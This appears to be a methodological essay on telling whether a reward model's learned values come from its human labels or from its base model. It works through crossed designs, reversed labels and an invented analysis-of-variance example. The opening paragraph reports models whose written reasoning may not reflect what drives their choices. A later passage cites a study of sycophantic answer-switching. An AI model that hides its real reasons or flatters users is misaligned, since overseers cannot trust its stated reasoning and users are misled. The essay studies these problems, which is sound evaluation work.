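In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes less encouraging recent experience at Anthropic. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models were. A model could therefore cite the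 constitution in its written reasoning but choose for other reasons, or follow the constitution without mentioning it. To find out how widely a change in the constitution affects behaviour, testers need to compare what the models do in unfamiliar tasks, including tasks where the AI has another name and no one asks about its values.

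## Designing and reading a combined test

A tester can find out both how closely each base model follows its labels and whether different base models respond the same way by training every chosen base model on every chosen dataset, which statisticians call a crossed design. Neither a reversal test on one base model nor a comparison of base models alone can show both. Itzhak and colleagues used a crossed design to trace cognitive biases. To trace a value, the most useful datasets are the original labels and the same labels reversed.

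### Before any training

Suppose a developer wants to know why a reward model favours candid replies over flattering ones. The tester first measures this preference, for example as the average probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the candid reply across 200 pairs of replies. Before any training, the tester also asks some raters the same questions again, in a different order and wording, and checks whether the comparisons can determine the value at all. If either check fails, it is better to stop and collect different data, because more training runs won't fix the problem.

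The 200 test pairs, or probes, should differ from the training comparisons in subject and format. If the raters compared comments on short stories, the probes could be about a business plan, a rash or a wedding speech. The two replies in each probe should match in length and politeness. It also helps to add about 50 probes that closely resemble the training comparisons. If reversing the labels changes the scores on those 50 but not on the other 200, the model has learned something narrower than candour.

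A reasonable plan uses two base models and three sets of labels: the original ones, a version with the candour comparisons reversed, and the labels that each base model produces for itself, as a no-label control. Three random seeds for each combination bring the total to 18 training runs. As a positive control, the tester can also supplement both sets of human labels with a few hundred pairs that teach an arbitrary preference, such as the taste for poems about the sun. This needs no extra runs.

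Training with several seeds is worth the extra compute. For some biases, Itzhak and colleagues got scores near zero with one seed and much higher scores with another. Adding probes doesn't show this variation, because even 2,000 probes of one trained model describe only one training run.

Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the whole analysis, including the probes, the scale, the rule for excluding failed runs and the smallest change that would matter. There are dozens of possible word lists, prompts and checkpoints, so someone who picks the analysis afterwards can nearly always find some difference between two base models.

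### An invented example

Suppose the raters favoured the candid reply in 75% of the relevant comparisons, so the reversed labels favour it in 25%. The results below are invented. Each is the average probability that the reward model gives to the candid reply:

| Base model | Original labels | Reversed labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

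The data effect is the difference between the column averages, 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. The learner effect is the difference between the row averages, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

A method called analysis of variance turns these effects into shares of the total variation. The column averages lie 0.10 above and below the overall average of 0.55, and the row averages lie 0.15 above and below it. Squaring these distances and adding them up over the four cells gives the sums of squares:

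data: 4 × 0.10² = 0.04

learner: 4 × 0.15² = 0.09

The squared distances of the four results from 0.55 add up to 0.13. The data's effect contributes 0.04 of that (31%) and the learner's contributes 0.09 (69%), so the two effects account for all the variation. Squaring exaggerates the larger effect, since the unsquared effects, 0.20 for the data and 0.30 for the learner, are in the ratio 40 to 60.

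Both models moved by exactly 0.20 when the labels changed. In the first column, model A's 0.80 is much closer to 75% than model B's 0.50 because model A already favored the raters' answers. A reader who looked only at that column would wrongly conclude that model A had learned from the raters and model B had not.

Repeating each run with different seeds shows how reliable these numbers are. If runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each cell averages three runs, the data effect has a standard error of about 0.03. An effect of 0.20 is then far too large to be due to chance.

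### When the models respond differently

If only model B's score on reversed labels changes and the other three cells stay the same, the interaction between the data and the learner changes too. An interaction is any variation that remains after subtracting the average effects of each.

| Model B, reversed labels | Data's share | Learner's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
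| 0.50 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

At 0.50, the labels move A by 0.20 and don't move B at all, so the average data effect of 0.10 describes neither model. A developer who read that the data accounts for 17% of the variation might expect new labels to have a small effect on both. At 0.70, the data's share is zero even though the labels moved each model by 0.20, because the changes are in opposite directions and cancel out. When the interaction is large, the tester should report each model separately instead of giving a single percentage.

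The effect of real training data depends on the learner. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how individual preference pairs affect different language models and found that a pair that helps one model may harm another. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, the choice of instruction dataset separated the OLMo models somewhat but made little visible difference to the T5 models.

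Some interactions appear only because of the scale used to measure the effect. If reversed labels lower the log-odds of the candid reply by 1, a model that starts at a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.27, but one that starts at 0.95 falls only to 0.87. The models show the same change in log-odds but very different changes in probability, so the plan should specify the scale in advance.

Interactions are also harder to measure. With the same three seeds, the difference between the two models' responses has a standard error of about 0.06, twice that of the data effect. Measuring it as precisely as the data effect would take 12 seeds per cell.

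### Why the percentages depend on the tester's choices

Geneticists use the same method to estimate heritability, the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plants that vary in height. If all the plants grow in identical soil, genes account for nearly all the variation. If some grow in poor soil, the genetic share falls, although the genes work as before.

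Lewontin's main objection to reading shares of variance as causes was that the split depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled" (*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, 1974, reprinted 2006; quoted in *Diversity and its causes*). In a test of learned values, base models correspond to genotypes and datasets to environments.

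The objection applies fully to the invented example. Suppose the tester reverses only half of the candour labels, so that 50% of them favour the candid reply, and the models respond in proportion. Or suppose the tester replaces model B with a model C that scores 0.75 on the original labels and 0.55 on the reversed ones:

| Test | Data effect | Learner effect | Data's share | Movement per point of label change |
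|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B, all labels reversed | 0.20 | 0.30 | 31% | 0.4 |
| Models A and B, half reversed | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Models A and C, all reversed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 94% | 0.4 |

The data's share ranges from 10% to 94%, though model A responds to its labels the same way throughout. The last column is the slope, as in the survey example. In the first row, the share of labels favouring candour fell by 50 points and the reward model's probability fell by 20, so the slope is 0.4. A learner that reproduced the labels would have a slope of 1.

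The slope is therefore the number to report, for each model separately and with its variation across seeds. It also isn't perfectly constant, since more comparisons usually raise it and a model may respond differently to small and large changes. A tester can check for that difference by including the half-reversed dataset. There is no equivalent unit for the learner, because base models don't fall on a natural scale, so a tester can only report the difference between two named models trained on the same labels.

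Percentages can still be useful if the choices behind them match a real decision. *Diversity and its causes* asks whether the analysis should weight all combinations equally, follow the researcher's interests or reflect the conditions that exist. For a developer, the relevant conditions are the base models it might use and the labels other groups of raters might give. Reversing every label is good for detecting a response, but few groups disagree about everything, so it can make the share attributed to the data look larger than it would be in practice.

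Published shares have the same limits. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 partly because versions of the two models already showed contrasting biases. They also cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of the other. Different choices could have changed the shares attributed to pretraining and instruction data.

A result for one trait also can't be assumed to apply to another. Itzhak and colleagues attribute most cognitive biases to pretraining, but *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that the tendency to give in to biasing cues appears mainly in fine-tuning. When the prompt contained such a cue, for example a suggested answer, models gave up an answer they knew 5.3% of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% of the time after it.

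### Reading the pattern of results

The tester should read this table from the top and stop at the first row that fits.

| What the tester finds | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People often contradict their own earlier answers | Unstable answers | Clarify the questions, give people time to deliberate, and ask again before training |
| Base models that predict people's answers equally well disagree about the value, and more answers of the same kind couldn't settle it | A value that the data doesn't determine | Collect a different kind of comparison, or state the assumption that decides the answer |
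| Reversal changes little, but more comparisons, or ones that bear directly on the value, change it | Weak data | Write pairs of replies that differ in this value and little else |
| Reversal changes little even with plenty of direct comparisons, and the model passes the positive control | A prior-driven value | Change the base model or the training method, and don't claim that the people consulted decided the value |
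| Reversal changes the value, but the no-label control matches the model trained on the original labels | Redundant labels | Buy fewer labels for this value, but keep asking a small sample of people in case opinion shifts |
| Reversal changes the value, and the no-label control differs from the model trained on the original labels | A label-driven value | Correct unwanted results by relabelling, and check whom the raters represent |

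The order matters because problems with the answers can look like any of the later patterns. A value can look label-driven because of a mere habit of the raters, or because the data leaves something undetermined, as with response C in the earlier Bradley-Terry example.

Finding no sensitivity only means that the model didn't respond to the particular change the analyst made. Kallioinen and colleagues give the same caution about power-scaling. A value that stays the same when the labels are reversed might still change with different prompts, a weaker penalty or a longer run.

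Many results will fall between the rows. Suppose the no-label controls in the invented example score 0.82 for model A and 0.35 for model B. The original labels were then almost redundant for A, which scored 0.80 with them, but they raised B from 0.35 to 0.50. Neither value is purely prior-driven, because both models responded to reversal, but a slope of 0.4 means the prior still has a lot of influence. The obvious next step is to double the number of candour comparisons. If the slope rises, too few comparisons were part of the cause. If it stays at 0.4, the developer will have to change the learner to give the raters more influence.

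### When retraining is too expensive

A tester can best reduce the number of runs by using fewer base models. Testing only the model that the developer plans to use, with two sets of labels and three seeds for each, takes six runs and gives the slope for that model. Cutting seeds instead would leave the tester unable to tell an effect from chance.

Smaller models are the next option. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) pretrained language models of several sizes on ten different collections of text. Changing the text generally affected the losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less compute, in much the same way as those of a 760-million-parameter model. This held even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. With 370 times less compute, the match was poor on two of the six test sets.

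Small runs can mislead if the training settings are wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Their explanation starts from the effect of one training step of size η on the test loss:

change in loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × c

Here, a measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the test's, and c measures the effect of curvature. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and c = 10, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At η = 0.01, the first reduces the loss more (0.0095 against 0.0079), but at η = 0.1 the second does (0.07 against 0.05). The researchers therefore recommend very low learning rates for small runs. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a small model's results and those of a carefully tuned billion-parameter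 model to above 0.95.

That remedy suits a developer who wants to rank datasets, but it suits a tester less well, because a model that barely learns will barely respond to reversed labels, and its slope will be too low. Both studies also measured how well models predict text after pretraining, not what they value after preference training. Small models could also understate the learner effect, since the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size in Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma. A tester who relies on small models should still train one full-size model on the original and reversed labels to check the slope.

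Influence estimates avoid retraining, and with preference data they have mainly succeeded in finding suspicious labels. The method scores each comparison by its effect on the loss for a chosen set of validation examples. When Min and colleagues altered some labels to favour longer or more flattering replies, an altered comparison got a more suspicious score than an unaltered one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. In the original data, 100 flagged comparisons contained over three times as many labelling mistakes as 100 random ones. As few as 50 validation examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With examples from another dataset, the success rate was only 62%.

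Influence methods can fail when the relevant examples are rare. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* mixed 20 harmful examples into fine-tuning data for a Llama 2 model and checked whether the example with the highest influence on a harmful answer was harmful. Three influence methods succeeded at least 92% of the time when harmful examples made up half of the data, but less than 8% of the time when they made up 8% of it. A simpler method, looking for training examples with similar internal representations, succeeded about 98% of the time in both cases. Comparisons about candour could easily make up less than 8% of a general preference dataset.

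Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 preference comparisons into thirds by influence score and continued training on each third. The middle third was the most useful, while the top third led to overfitting. Computing the scores took about ten hours for a model with a billion parameters. A faster substitute, which only requires running two versions of the model on each comparison, took five minutes and selected roughly 70% to 77% of the same comparisons.

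No one has shown that an influence method can supply the slope. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* checked its scores by training 270 small models with different groups of data removed, but warns that the scores may not predict the size of retraining's effect. In Khaddaj and colleagues' test on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual losses after retraining reached only about 0.21. Part of the difficulty is chance. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that even the true effect of removing one example varies considerably from run to run.

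Influence scores can still help a tester with a small budget, who could use them to pick the 500 comparisons that seem to affect candour most, reverse their labels and retrain. The slope would overstate the effect of an average label, so the tester should also do a second run, reversing 500 candour comparisons chosen at random.
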